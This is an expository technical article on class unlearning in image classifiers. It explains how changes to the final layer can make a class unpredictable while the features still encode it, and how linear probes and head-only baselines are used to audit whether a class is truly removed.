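# Residual class information in a network's features after class unlearning

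## Class unlearning and the parts of a classifier

Class unlearning modifies a trained classifier so that it no longer recognises one or more of its classes. It is part of machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. In face recognition, for example, each class is a person, so someone who withdraws consent is in effect asking the operator to remove a class. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) lists further reasons to unlearn data, including outdated examples, poisoned samples, wrong labels and harmful biases.

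The forget class is the class to remove, and the retain classes are all the others. The forget set is the training data of the forget class, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The original model is the model before unlearning.

A classifier can stop predicting a class because its features no longer distinguish that class from others, or because the final step that maps features to labels has changed while the features remain as informative as before. Accuracy may be the same in both cases, so judging whether the class has been removed requires examining the network's features. It also requires a baseline for comparison, because a network that was never trained on a class can often still distinguish its members from other inputs.

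### Output measures

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-class inputs that the model labels correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for the retain classes. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) report typical values in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, and then removed one class at a time. The original model scored 93.98% on both forget and retain classes. After a common unlearning method (Random Label, described below), forget accuracy was zero and retain accuracy was 92.93%. A network that had never trained on the class scored zero and 94.74%. The unlearning looks almost perfect by these measures, but they show only output forgetting, which means that the model no longer predicts the forget class. They don't measure whether its features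 still contain information about that class.

Papers use the same metric names for different calculations. Some compute forget accuracy on the forget set itself and others on held-out images of the same class, but only the held-out figure measures whether the network recognizes the class rather than remembers particular images. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) reports "unlearning accuracy", which is one minus accuracy on the forget set, so the goal is 100%. Test accuracy also depends on whether the test set includes the forget class. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022), retraining without one of five classes raised test error from 16.3% to 32.5% because the removed class was still in the test set. Jeon and colleagues' retrained network reaches 95.64% on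 CIFAR-10 test data, which is possible only if the test set omits the forget class, since that class makes up a tenth of the full set.

Many papers also run a membership inference attack, in which an auxiliary classifier tries to predict from a model's outputs whether a given example was in the training data. Gao and colleagues omit it because they want to know whether anyone can retrieve knowledge of the forgotten class, not whether single examples were used in training.

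### Encoder, head and linear decodability

Most image classifiers have the form

f(x) = W h(x) + b

Here x is the input and h is the encoder, which comprises all layers before the last one. The encoder turns x into a vector of p numbers, h(x), the features of x. The head is the final linear layer. It consists of a matrix W, with one row w_c for each class c, and a vector b, with one bias b_c for each class. The score of class c is w_c · h(x) + b_c, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. (Some papers draw the border earlier: Jeon and colleagues count the last one to three linear layers as the head.)

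In a ResNet-18 for ten classes, h(x) has 512 entries, so the head's W and b together hold only 5,130 of the network's about 11 million parameters. Every prediction still passes through the head. Any head can use only the information in h(x), and the network's current head may leave some of that information unused.

For example, suppose the encoder produces only two features, so that every input is a point in the plane. Forget-class inputs land near (4, 1) and retain-class inputs near (1, 4), and the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal, separates the two groups. A head that uses the first coordinate as the forget score and the second as the retain score labels every point correctly. Subtracting 10 from the forget score changes the scores at (4, 1) to −6 and 1, so every point receives the retain label and forget accuracy falls to zero. The features have not changed, so the diagonal still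 separates the groups, and anyone with labelled examples of both can fit a new line that identifies the forget class again.

A class is linearly decodable from the features if some vector v and number a make v · h(x) + a positive for inputs of the class and negative for all others. With real data this holds for most inputs but not all, so researchers measure it with a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features. To make the class undecodable, training would have to change the encoder, for instance by moving the forget-class points into the cloud around (1, 4). A linear probe can also fail when the class is still decodable by a nonlinear classifier. If the forget-class points sat inside a ring of retain-class points, a circle would separate the two groups but no straight line would.

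The picture of the features does not show why the points lie where they do. An encoder trained to tell trucks from ships and horses, but never trained on airplanes, may still place airplanes in a separate region. Linear decodability of a class therefore does not establish that training on the forget set produced it.

### The retrained model

To separate the two, researchers train a second model by the same procedure on the retain set alone. This retrained model cannot contain anything learned from the forget set, so Kurmanji and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning covers faster methods that alter the original model and aim for a similar result. Researchers want these methods because retraining takes a long time. Jeon and colleagues needed 155 minutes to retrain ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.5 to 6.5 minutes for the approximate methods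 they tried. For the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, retraining took about 44 hours, and the approximate methods took between 82 minutes and 13 hours.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, explain why the comparison has to be with such a model. If a dataset consists of faces, one can infer that the deleted images probably show two eyes, without looking at the network at all. What matters is the additional information that someone can extract from the weights and could not have inferred from the retain set. They turn this into a definition. Let D be the full training data, D_r the retain set, w the weights after training, and S the unlearning procedure. Let f be a readout function, meaning anything one might compute from the weights. Forgetting is complete with respect to f if there is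 some procedure S₀, which makes no use of the forget set, such that

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The comparison is between distributions because training is random, so two runs on the same data end in different weights. Any measurement of the unlearned model, such as the accuracy of a linear probe, should look like the same measurement of a model trained without the forget set.

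Under this definition, a probe can still be highly accurate after perfect unlearning, as long as a probe of the retrained model is equally accurate. Residual class information is therefore information about the forget class that is easier to extract from the unlearned model than from the retrained one. The retrained model is the usual reference, although critics dispute that matching one particular retrained model is either necessary or sufficient for unlearning.

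A model retrained without a whole class has no training examples with the forget label, so it never predicts that label and its forget accuracy is zero. Retraining gives a different target when only part of a class is removed. After Golatkar and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network without 100 images of one class, it misclassified only 19.3% of those images, because it had learned the class from the remaining ones. Zero forget accuracy is therefore the correct result for class unlearning, but it is a weak test because a very small change to the head can produce it.

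The class information in a retrained model also depends on the weights it started from. Gao and colleagues trained their ResNets from random weights, but started their vision transformers (image models built from attention layers) from ImageNet weights. Jeon and colleagues also used pretrained weights for their transformers, and Golatkar and colleagues pretrained their networks on CIFAR-100, a set of 100 other classes. A transformer that starts from ImageNet weights and is retrained without the cats of CIFAR-10 has still been trained on many other images of cats. It is a fair reference for measuring the influence of the forget set, but a poor substitute for a network that was never trained on cats.

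### Class means and neural collapse

Much of the theory about what unlearning does to a classifier relies on a regularity in the features of well-trained networks. For each class c, take the average of the features of its training inputs. This is the class mean, μ_c. The average over all classes is the global mean, μ_G. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked these quantities for three families of networks on seven image datasets. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training data, and found four tendencies, which they named neural collapse:

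- NC1: the features of each class gather at the class mean, so that the variation within classes shrinks towards zero.
- NC2: the centred means μ_c − μ_G become equally long and spread out evenly. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to −1/(C − 1), the widest spacing that all pairs can have at once. Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, ten classes about 96 degrees.
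- NC3: each row w_c of the head comes to point in the same direction as its centred class mean.
- NC4: the head's decision becomes the same as choosing the class whose mean lies nearest to h(x).

In a collapsed network, each class has a tight cluster in feature space and a row of W that points at the cluster. Unlearning can break this match by turning the row away or by dispersing the cluster. Gao and colleagues measure the match as the distance between w_c and μ_c − μ_G after scaling both to length one. They also report nearest-class-centre accuracy, the share of inputs whose features lie closest to the mean of their own class. This accuracy doesn't depend on the head, so no change to W or b can lower it.

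Proofs that assume full collapse describe an ideal case. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, a 2024 paper on removing hidden triggers, stresses that collapse is gradual and begins before training error reaches zero.

Neural collapse is also a property of training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 do not collapse on test images. Clusters in an audit that uses held-out images should therefore be looser than the theory assumes. Training length also matters. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 to 350 epochs (passes through the data), while Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their transformers for ten, so there is less reason to expect collapse in the transformers.

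### Unlearning methods in common use

A small number of methods recur across the literature. All of them start from the weights of the original model.

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone and relies on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when training goes on without the old data.
- NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set by gradient ascent while lowering it on the retain set; as *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) points out, a single weight β sets the balance, with plain fine-tuning at β = 1 and pure gradient ascent (NegGrad) at β = 0.
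- Random Label gives the forget-set images random labels and fine-tunes the model on them.
- SalUn combines random labels with a mask, so that training updates only the weights most salient for the forget set, as *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) summarises it.
- SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's output probabilities on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set.
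- Bad Teacher trains a copy to imitate the original model on retain data and an incompetent, randomly initialised network on forget data.
- UNSIR generates noise that maximises the loss for the forget class, trains on that noise together with some retain data to damage the relevant weights, and then repairs the model with retain data alone.
- SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, with no further training.
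- Amnesiac unlearning stores the weight updates from each training batch and subtracts those from batches that contained forget data.
- Boundary Shrink relabels each forget-set image with the nearest other class and fine-tunes, so that the neighbouring classes take over the forget class's region.
- EU-k resets the last k layers and retrains them on the retain set with all earlier layers frozen, and CF-k fine-tunes the same layers without the reset.

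Results reported under the same method name can vary widely between papers. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Golatkar and colleagues' network still classified 90% of the forget set correctly, while Gao and colleagues measured 47.67% on held-out images and Jeon and colleagues measured 0% on the forget set. Differences in learning rate and length of training probably explain much of the spread. Papers also use method names inconsistently. Jeon and colleagues list an implementation of NegGrad+ as gradient ascent. Amnesiac unlearning and random relabelling come from the same paper, so a result reported as Amnesiac unlearning may refer to either procedure.

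### Early history

Two papers described the problem before most of these methods existed. Both are now dated, and their experiments used small datasets, but later work still takes its baselines from them.

Golatkar and colleagues opened with the example of a digit recogniser whose makers drop the digit 9 by returning nine scores instead of ten. The network may still contain information about the 9 that no longer shows in its output. One of their baselines, "hiding", deletes the forget class's row from the last layer in this way. On CIFAR-10, hiding and another baseline, negative gradient, both produced 100% error on the forget set, the same as retraining. They then trained each model on the forgotten data again and counted the epochs until its loss fell below a threshold. The baselines relearned the data quickly. Their own methods, which add noise to weights that matter little for the retain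 set, took longer, closer to a network never trained on the data. They concluded from the speed of relearning that the baselines had removed very little information from the weights, but they did not train linear probes on the features.

Golatkar and colleagues' diagnosis has held up better than their noise-based method. Goel and colleagues tested the method on a five-class subset of CIFAR-10, following Golatkar and colleagues' training procedure. Afterward the network still assigned 94.6% of the forget set to the forget class, compared with 92.3% before. Goel and colleagues' simple alternatives did better, judged by the network's outputs. In a network trained with their own procedure, resetting and retraining only the last layer (EU-1) cut the share assigned to the forget class from 98.0% to 9.6%, and resetting ten layers cut it to 2.0%.

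Goel and colleagues used EU-k and CF-k to produce models with a known amount of unlearning, so that they could find out which tests told the models apart. They did not present either as a good way to unlearn. On a 110-layer ResNet, the ordinary class-removal test failed to separate the models, because applying EU-1 to the last layer alone was enough to bring its scores to the level of full retraining. They therefore built a harder test, Interclass Confusion, which swaps the labels of some training images between two similar classes, such as cat and dog, trains a model on the result, and then applies the unlearning method to remove the mislabelled images. A model retrained without those images should not show the induced confusion, so any excess confusion after unlearning must come from the deleted data rather than from the general usefulness of the features. Most of the confusion remained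 after EU-1, and it declined as k grew. Goel and colleagues inferred that earlier layers still held information about the deleted images, and that methods which modify only the final layer leave most of it in place. The deleted data in this test were mislabelled examples from classes that the model kept, so the result applies to the removal of a whole class only by analogy.

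## How a change to the last layer can hide a class

EU-1 passed the ordinary class-removal test although it changes only the last layer. Even lowering a single number in that layer can bring forget accuracy to zero, and slightly more elaborate changes do well on tests that compare a model's output probabilities with those of a retrained model. None of these changes alters the encoder, so an auditor can use them as a baseline. If one of them scores as well as the unlearning method under test, the scores are not evidence that the method altered the features.

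### Lowering one bias

The two-feature example subtracted 10 from the forget score. In a real network, subtracting a constant β from b_k, the bias of forget class k, likewise lowers that class's score by β on every input. Once β is larger than the forget class's biggest lead over the runner-up on any input, the model never predicts the class. Retain accuracy cannot fall, because only predictions of the forget class change, and those were already wrong on retain-class images. It rises slightly whenever the runner-up was the correct class.

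In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this on ResNet-18 and named it BiasShift. On CIFAR-10, with β = 15, forget accuracy fell from 93.20% to zero. Retain accuracy rose from 95.53% to 96.14%, slightly above the 95.67% of a network retrained from random weights. The same edit worked on CIFAR-100 (β = 25) and on Tiny-ImageNet (β = 10), a set of small photographs in 200 classes, again with no loss of retain accuracy. It took less than a hundred-thousandth of the time needed for retraining. Zheng and colleagues use BiasShift to show that forget accuracy, retain accuracy and running time cannot rule out such a shortcut, and they do not recommend it as an unlearning method.

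As β grows, the output probabilities approach those of a model whose head has no row for the forget class, so BiasShift is almost the same operation as "hiding", the baseline Golatkar and colleagues used in 2019.

Anyone who can read the head's parameters can tell which class the operator removed, because its bias is near −15 and the rest are near zero. In a face recogniser, this could identify the person who asked for removal, even though the bias contains nothing about the person's photographs.

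A low bias does not prove that someone took a shortcut, because ordinary training produces one too. For a training image with label y, the derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the bias of class c is

∂L/∂b_c = p_c − 1 if c = y, and p_c otherwise

where p_c is the probability that the model assigns to class c. Gradient descent moves each bias against its derivative, so every image raises the bias of its own class and lowers all the others. A class with no training images never gets the upward push. Retraining and fine-tuning on the retain set therefore both lower the missing class's bias, in ever smaller steps as p_c approaches zero. Weight decay and the choice of optimiser can alter the path.

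Zheng and colleagues measure the effect with a Bias Stability Coefficient, which is 100% divided by one plus the gap between the average forget bias and the average retain bias. Their CIFAR-10 scores correspond to gaps of about 0.03 for the original model, 0.16 for the retrained model, 0.64 for SCRUB and 15 for BiasShift. The missing class had the lowest bias of all ten classes in the retrained model, so an outsider could have guessed which class was missing from that model too.

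They count a smaller gap as better and propose two methods that keep it small. One trains the head on the forget set with the gradient of the forget-class bias reversed, then repairs it on the retain set. The other fine-tunes the head on the retain set and adds a penalty when the forget-class bias drops below a chosen minimum. Both reach zero forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 with gaps of about 0.03. The original model has the same gap, while a model trained without the class has one five times as large. The methods make the removed class harder to spot in the biases, which may be useful, but both freeze the encoder. An auditor who looked only for an outlying bias would therefore pass a model whose features are still those of the original.

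### Head distillation

Some audits compare output probabilities as well as predictions. Jeon and colleagues designed a head-only method, head distillation, to see how such tests cope. It works as follows:

1. Copy the original model, freeze the copy's encoder and leave only its head trainable.
2. Run each training image through the original model and set the forget-class score to minus infinity.
3. Convert the remaining scores into probabilities.
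4. Train the copy's head to reproduce those probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss.

If z_c is the original model's score for class c, the target probability for each retain class is

p̃_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_{j≠k} exp(z_j)

and the target for the forget class is zero. Suppose the original model gives an image 90% airplane, 6% bird, 3% ship and 1% for everything else. After masking, the target is 60% bird, 30% ship and 10% for the rest. A network that never trained on airplanes would also have to spread its predictions over other classes, and Jeon and colleagues expect the masked scores to resemble the scores of such a network.

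A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified the entire forget set after head distillation. It did the same after each of five other methods: fine-tuning, Random Label, gradient ascent, SalUn, and ℓ1-sparse, which fine-tunes with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Head distillation took 6.2 seconds, and the other methods took between 177 and 386. The head-distilled model's test accuracy was within 0.42 percentage points of the retrained model's.

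Head distillation came closest to the model retrained from random weights on the membership inference attack. The attack's success rate differed by 8.59 points, compared with 9.08 to 14.73 points for the other methods. Jeon and colleagues also computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. Head distillation had the second-lowest divergence, at 0.519, while the other methods ranged from 0.469 to 0.788. Head distillation also did well when they removed several classes or randomly chosen images.

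A difference of 8.59 points is not small, so the attack did detect something that distinguishes head distillation from retraining. But the difference was larger for every other method, including those that train the whole network. Ranking the methods by this test would therefore put head distillation first, even though it certainly left the features unchanged.

Lowering b_k alone can bring the outputs of a head with bias terms arbitrarily close to the masked targets, because the other classes' scores produce exactly p̃_c without class k. A model with a large bias shift should therefore behave much like a head-distilled one on these tests. This is convenient for an auditor because a bias shift needs no training.

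### A flipped weight vector

BiasShift and head distillation are deliberate demonstrations that changing the head can hide a class. Gao and colleagues show that gradient ascent, a standard unlearning method, can also change the head while leaving the features unchanged. Their Proposition 1 concerns a fully collapsed network with centred class means and no biases in the head. The features stay fixed during unlearning, so only the head's weight matrix W can change.

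The loss is the average cross-entropy on the retain classes, minus the cross-entropy on the forget class, plus a penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² that stops the weights from growing without limit. At the minimum the derivative with respect to w_k, the forget class's row, is zero. Write p_k(μ_i) for the probability that the head assigns to class k at the point μ_i. Then

λ w_k = −μ_k + p_k(μ_k) μ_k − (1/(C−1)) Σ_{i≠k} p_k(μ_i) μ_i

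By symmetry p_k(μ_i) has the same value p for every retain class, and because the centred means add up to zero, the retain means add up to −μ_k. The equation becomes

λ w_k = −(1 − p_k(μ_k) − p/(C−1)) μ_k

Once the class is suppressed, both probabilities are small, so the bracket is positive and w_k points directly away from the forget class's mean, μ_k, instead of directly toward it as it did before unlearning. Gao and colleagues write the result as w_k = −(1−γ)μ_k. Each retain class's row becomes proportional to αμ_i + βμ_k, a mixture of its own mean and the forget class's mean, where α, β and γ are all between 0 and 1.

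Take three classes with means of length one, 120 degrees apart, so that the product of any two different means is −0.5. Class 1 is the forget class. Before unlearning each row equals its class mean, and an input at μ₁ scores 1 for class 1 and −0.5 for the others. After unlearning, let

w₁ = −0.5 μ₁, w₂ = 0.9 μ₂ + 0.1 μ₁, w₃ = 0.9 μ₃ + 0.1 μ₁

| Input at | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Score for class 3 | Prediction |
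|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.35 | class 2 or 3 |
| μ₂ | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.50 | class 2 |
| μ₃ | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.85 | class 3 |

The model no longer predicts class 1 and still gets the other two right, but the three points have not moved. Setting w₁ back to μ₁ gives an input at μ₁ a score of 1 for class 1 and −0.35 for the others, so replacing one row of the head restores the class.

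The bounds on α, β and γ do not guarantee zero forget accuracy for ordinary scores. If w₁ were −0.1 μ₁ in the example, an input at μ₁ would score −0.1 for class 1, and the model would still predict that class. Gao and colleagues avoid this in their corollary by having the model predict the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the features, so it never predicts a class whose vector is at 180 degrees to them.

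Trained networks showed the misalignment that the proposition predicts. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, the last-layer rows of the retain classes still pointed roughly along their class means, while the forget class's row had moved well away from its own. The changed last layer is therefore a good explanation for the zero forget accuracy, but the proposition also assumes that the features did not change, and the misalignment does not show this. After NegGrad+, only 52% of forget-class test images still lay nearest to the mean of their own class, compared with 94% in the original model and 47% in a network retrained from random weights. The encoder had clearly changed, even though NegGrad+ is the type of method that the proposition describes. Random Label fits the explanation better, since 80% of the images still lay nearest to their class mean.

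### Standard methods applied to the head alone

Gao and colleagues then ran the standard methods twice, once on the whole network and once with the encoder frozen. The table gives their average test accuracies in percent, with retain accuracy before forget accuracy. The SVD method estimates which feature directions serve the forget class and suppresses them in the weights without gradient training.

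| Method | CIFAR-10, one class: whole network | CIFAR-10, one class: head only | CIFAR-100, ten classes: whole network | CIFAR-100, ten classes: head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.26 / 47.67 | 93.20 / 0.00 | 74.53 / 64.96 | 73.51 / 0.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 / 0.00 | 93.08 / 0.00 | 70.80 / 0.28 | 66.85 / 0.00 |
| Random Label | 92.93 / 0.00 | 93.39 / 0.00 | 72.19 / 0.00 | 74.09 / 2.32 |
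| SalUn | 93.19 / 0.00 | 93.38 / 0.00 | 72.92 / 0.06 | 73.98 / 4.18 |
| SVD | 92.02 / 0.00 | 93.53 / 0.01 | 73.10 / 55.56 | 74.13 / 50.56 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 / 0.00 | 93.12 / 0.00 | 74.56 / 0.32 | 74.01 / 0.00 |
| UNSIR | 91.84 / 0.48 | 94.48 / 0.00 | 73.58 / 14.58 | 74.27 / 0.52 |

For one CIFAR-10 class, the head-only version has the higher retain accuracy in six of the seven methods, and its forget accuracy is practically zero in all seven. Plain fine-tuning lowers forget accuracy far more when the encoder is frozen. Zheng and colleagues ran this head-only fine-tuning, which is the same as CF-1, as a baseline under a different name. They got a similar result, with 95.98% accuracy on the retain classes and zero on the forget class.

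The ten-class results are less uniform. Head-only NegGrad+ has about four points lower retain accuracy than the full version, head-only Random Label and SalUn leave forget accuracy at a few percent, and SVD fails in both versions. So ordinary accuracy sometimes distinguishes the two versions, but the one that trained the encoder doesn't always score better.

A linear probe would give the same result on any of the head-only models as on the original model, because their features are identical. For one CIFAR-10 class, the forget probe accuracy is 94%, though not all of that counts as residual class information.

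### The head-only baseline in an audit

An auditor who has the original model can build a baseline that changes only the last layer before running more demanding tests. The right baseline depends on the measures in use. A bias shift is enough to test forget accuracy and retain accuracy. Head distillation, or a very large bias shift, suits measures that use probabilities, such as membership inference and output divergence. Rerunning the method under test with the encoder frozen gives the closest match, because it uses the same loss and data.

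A ResNet's features can change even when all its weights are frozen, because its batch normalisation layers update their running averages of the activations whenever the network processes data in training mode. The auditor should keep the encoder in evaluation mode and confirm that its features for a few images are the same before and after training.

The auditor then computes every output measure for the baseline, the unlearned model and the retrained model, preferably for several forget classes and random seeds. Gao and colleagues averaged over five to ten choices of forget classes per setting, which suggests how much repetition is practical on small datasets. If the baseline is as close to the retrained model as the unlearned model is, the measure cannot distinguish unlearning from a change to the head, and a good score is not evidence about the features. In the comparison by Jeon and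 colleagues, head distillation did as well as or better than SalUn on forget accuracy, membership inference and output divergence, so all three measures would fail this check for SalUn.

An auditor can also compare the weights of the unlearned model's encoder with those of the original. If the weights are identical, so are the features, and the method removed nothing from them. This comparison would have caught both of the bias-preserving methods described above. A difference in the weights proves little, since training nearly always changes them somewhat.

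### Outputs that match retraining exactly

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that doing better than the head-only baseline and having outputs that agree with the retrained model's on every training image do not determine what a method's features contain.

They start from a retrained model with encoder h_r and head matrix W, and pick a vector z₀, different from zero, that the head maps to zero: W z₀ = 0. Such vectors are plentiful. In a ResNet-18 for ten classes, with 512 features and 10 scores, they fill a space of at least 502 dimensions, called the null space of W. Now define a second encoder:

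h_u(x) = h_r(x) + z₀ if x is in the forget set
h_u(x) = h_r(x) if x is in the retain set

For a forget-set image the scores are

W h_u(x) = W h_r(x) + W z₀ = W h_r(x)

Both models have the same biases, so adding them changes nothing. The two models give the same scores on all the training data, so accuracy, output divergence and membership inference on those outputs give the same results for both. The features of the forget set still differ by z₀.

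Yong and colleagues add that a linear readout can detect this difference. For any vector v with v · z₀ ≠ 0, the value v · h(x) shifts by v · z₀ on the forget set and stays the same on the retain set. Their proof shows only this shift, but a long enough z₀ also makes the forget set perfectly separable. With v = z₀, the shift is ‖z₀‖², which grows faster than the spread of z₀ · h_r(x) as z₀ gets longer. For example, if a head uses two features and ignores a third, adding 100 to the third feature of every forget-set image changes no score, but a threshold on that feature then picks out the whole forget set.

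The shift matters because it makes the forget class easier to decode than it is in the retrained model. Different features alone would mean little, since two networks retrained from different random weights also have different features. The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. Nobody built it by running an unlearning method, and the construction covers the training images but doesn't establish what happens on new ones. Yong and colleagues call the result modest. Still, it shows that even a very thorough set of output tests can't replace an examination of the features.

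### Freezing the head instead

The opposite experiment fixes the head (W and b) and lets only the encoder change. The model's prediction for an image can then change only if that image's features change, so a method that succeeds must have changed the forget class's features.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, ran this control on CIFAR-10. Their method, DELETE, uses the same masked targets as head distillation, but it normally trains the whole network and uses only the forget set. The same targets can therefore produce forgetting in the head or in the encoder, depending on which layers are trained.

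| Method | Forget test accuracy: whole network | Forget test accuracy: head frozen | Retain test accuracy: whole network | Retain test accuracy: head frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.03 | 95.44 |
| Random Label | 1.60 | 6.90 | 82.18 | 85.51 |
| Boundary Shrink | 4.50 | 9.30 | 84.56 | 82.43 |
| Bad Teacher | 18.80 | 24.80 | 87.13 | 81.51 |
| Boundary Expand | 15.00 | 69.60 | 79.37 | 39.13 |

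Most methods forget slightly less with the head frozen, and DELETE does equally well. But Boundary Expand recognises 69.60% of forget-class test images and loses half of its retain accuracy. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that methods of its kind forget mainly in the classifier.

Boundary Expand may have failed with a frozen head for another reason. It adds an extra output class to the head, trains the network to put forget-set images into that class, and then deletes it. If the new row stays frozen at its untrained values, the method cannot work as designed. Its failure would then show only that it needs a trainable head, not that it leaves the features intact when the head is free. Also, the same pair of figures, 15.00 and 79.37, is listed for Boundary Expand in the ordinary comparison and for negative gradient in the frozen-head results, so one of the two entries may be a copying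 error.

Passing the control does not prove removal either. In the two-feature example, the forget class is near (4, 1) and the retain class is near (1, 4). With the original head frozen, the encoder can bring forget accuracy to zero by moving the forget-class points to (2, 3), on the retain side of the diagonal. But the second coordinate exceeds the first by 1 for the forget class and by 3 for the retain class, so a line where the difference is 2 still separates the classes. Zhou and colleagues scored the control on outputs alone, without a linear probe, so they could not have detected this separation.

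Training with a frozen head can also leave class information in the head's null space, the feature directions that don't affect its output, because the loss doesn't push the encoder to remove it. Gao and colleagues propose class-mean heads as a remedy, which go further than freezing by recomputing the head from the features during training.

### Image–text models

Some classifiers, such as CLIP, have no fixed head. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. It classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and choosing the label whose caption is most similar. The caption embeddings have the same role as the rows of W.

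Training the text encoder until the cat caption's embedding points away from the embeddings of cat images brings accuracy on cats to zero, just as flipping w_k does. If the image encoder stays fixed, the image embeddings remain as separable as before. A linear probe on them or a search for images similar to a given one would still find the cats, because neither uses captions.

Training the image encoder as well does not necessarily remove the class information. A loss that only penalises the similarity between cat images and the cat caption can be reduced by moving all the cat embeddings together to another part of the space, where they can still form a cluster. The head-only baseline for such a model negates the forget class's caption embedding and leaves both encoders unchanged. Measuring only how well images match captions may not distinguish this baseline from unlearning, so the audit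 has to probe the image embeddings.

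## Training a linear probe on the unlearned model

Because a linear probe replaces the old head, changes to that head have no effect on its score. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the encoder of the unlearned model.
2. Choose a layer, normally the one that feeds the head.
3. Run labelled images of all classes, including the forget class, through the encoder and save the features.
4. Train a linear classifier on the saved features.
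5. Measure its accuracy on forget-class images that neither the probe nor the encoder has trained on. This is the forget probe accuracy.
6. Measure its accuracy on held-out images of the retain classes, and report this retain probe accuracy beside it.

A probe is quick to train, but choices at each step can change the result a lot. Three groups probed a ResNet-18 retrained from random weights without one CIFAR-10 class. Yong and colleagues measured a forget probe accuracy of 45.1%, Gao and colleagues measured 77.35%, and Habbati, Merlo and colleagues measured 91.8% in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026). The groups also trained their networks differently, so the probes may not explain the whole spread. Either way, a score from one paper cannot serve as a benchmark for a score from another.

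### Features and images

The encoder, including its batch normalisation averages, must stay fixed while the probe is trained. Updating it would train the network further, which can restore class information that the features had lost. The simplest safeguard is to run each image through the encoder once, in evaluation mode and without random cropping or flipping, and then train the probe only on the saved vectors.

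The probe is usually trained on the input to the head, which in a ResNet-18 is the vector of 512 numbers after average pooling. If a network ends in several linear layers, the probe should take the input to the earliest of them, because any of these layers can hide the class from a probe placed after it. Probing the class scores would not test the features alone, since the head has already transformed them. A low probe score at the last feature layer doesn't rule out a higher one at an earlier layer.

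The images used to score the probe need to be chosen carefully because, in most methods, the encoder has trained on the forget set twice, once to recognise the class and once to unlearn it. It may therefore treat those images differently from new images of the same class. Random Label, for instance, could scatter the features of the airplanes it trained on while the features of new airplanes stay close together. Forget-set images can also be easier to identify than new ones. In Yong and colleagues' theoretical construction, an added vector marks every forget-set image and no other. A probe scored on the forget set would detect that mark whether or not the network can distinguish a new airplane from a truck.

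Scoring the probe on held-out images only partly avoids this problem, because the probe's training images matter too. A probe trained on marked airplanes would learn to rely on the mark and could miss airplanes without it. Gao and colleagues trained their probe on the full training set and scored it on the test set. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) also used labelled training images and scored on test images. An auditor can add a second version that never uses the forget set by training on half of the test images, scoring on the other half, and then swapping the halves. On CIFAR-100 this leaves only 50 training images per class, so the probe will be weaker. But if it detects the class much better than the standard version does, the encoder is treating the forget set differently from new images.

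### All classes, or the forget class against the rest

An all-class probe has one output per class, and a forget-class image counts as correct only if the forget class scores highest. Guessing gives 10% with ten equally common classes and 1% with a hundred. A forget-against-rest probe has only two outcomes, so guessing gives 50% when the two groups are equally large. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) uses a forget-against-rest probe to study models that several organisations train together, each holding different features of the same items.

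That paper also considers an idealised case in which the features of both groups form round Gaussian clouds of equal size. If d is the distance between the cloud centres and σ is the spread in each direction, the best linear classifier has accuracy

Φ( d / 2σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 2σ gives 84%, and a distance of 4σ gives 98%. To bring the probe down to chance, unlearning would have to make the centres coincide. Moving both clouds elsewhere in feature space would change nothing.

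In real data, the forget and retain groups are rarely equal in size. One class makes up 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 1% in CIFAR-100, so a probe that labels every image "rest" has 90% or 99% overall accuracy without identifying a single forget-class image. Reporting only the share of forget-class images that the probe identifies is also misleading, because a probe that labels every image "forget class" identifies them all. To avoid these errors, both groups should have equal weight in training, and the results should include the false positive rate, which is the share of retain-class images that the probe assigns to the forget class. This rate should also be reported for an all-class probe, because on CIFAR-100 the probe could assign a few images from each of many retain classes to the forget class and barely change the average retain accuracy.

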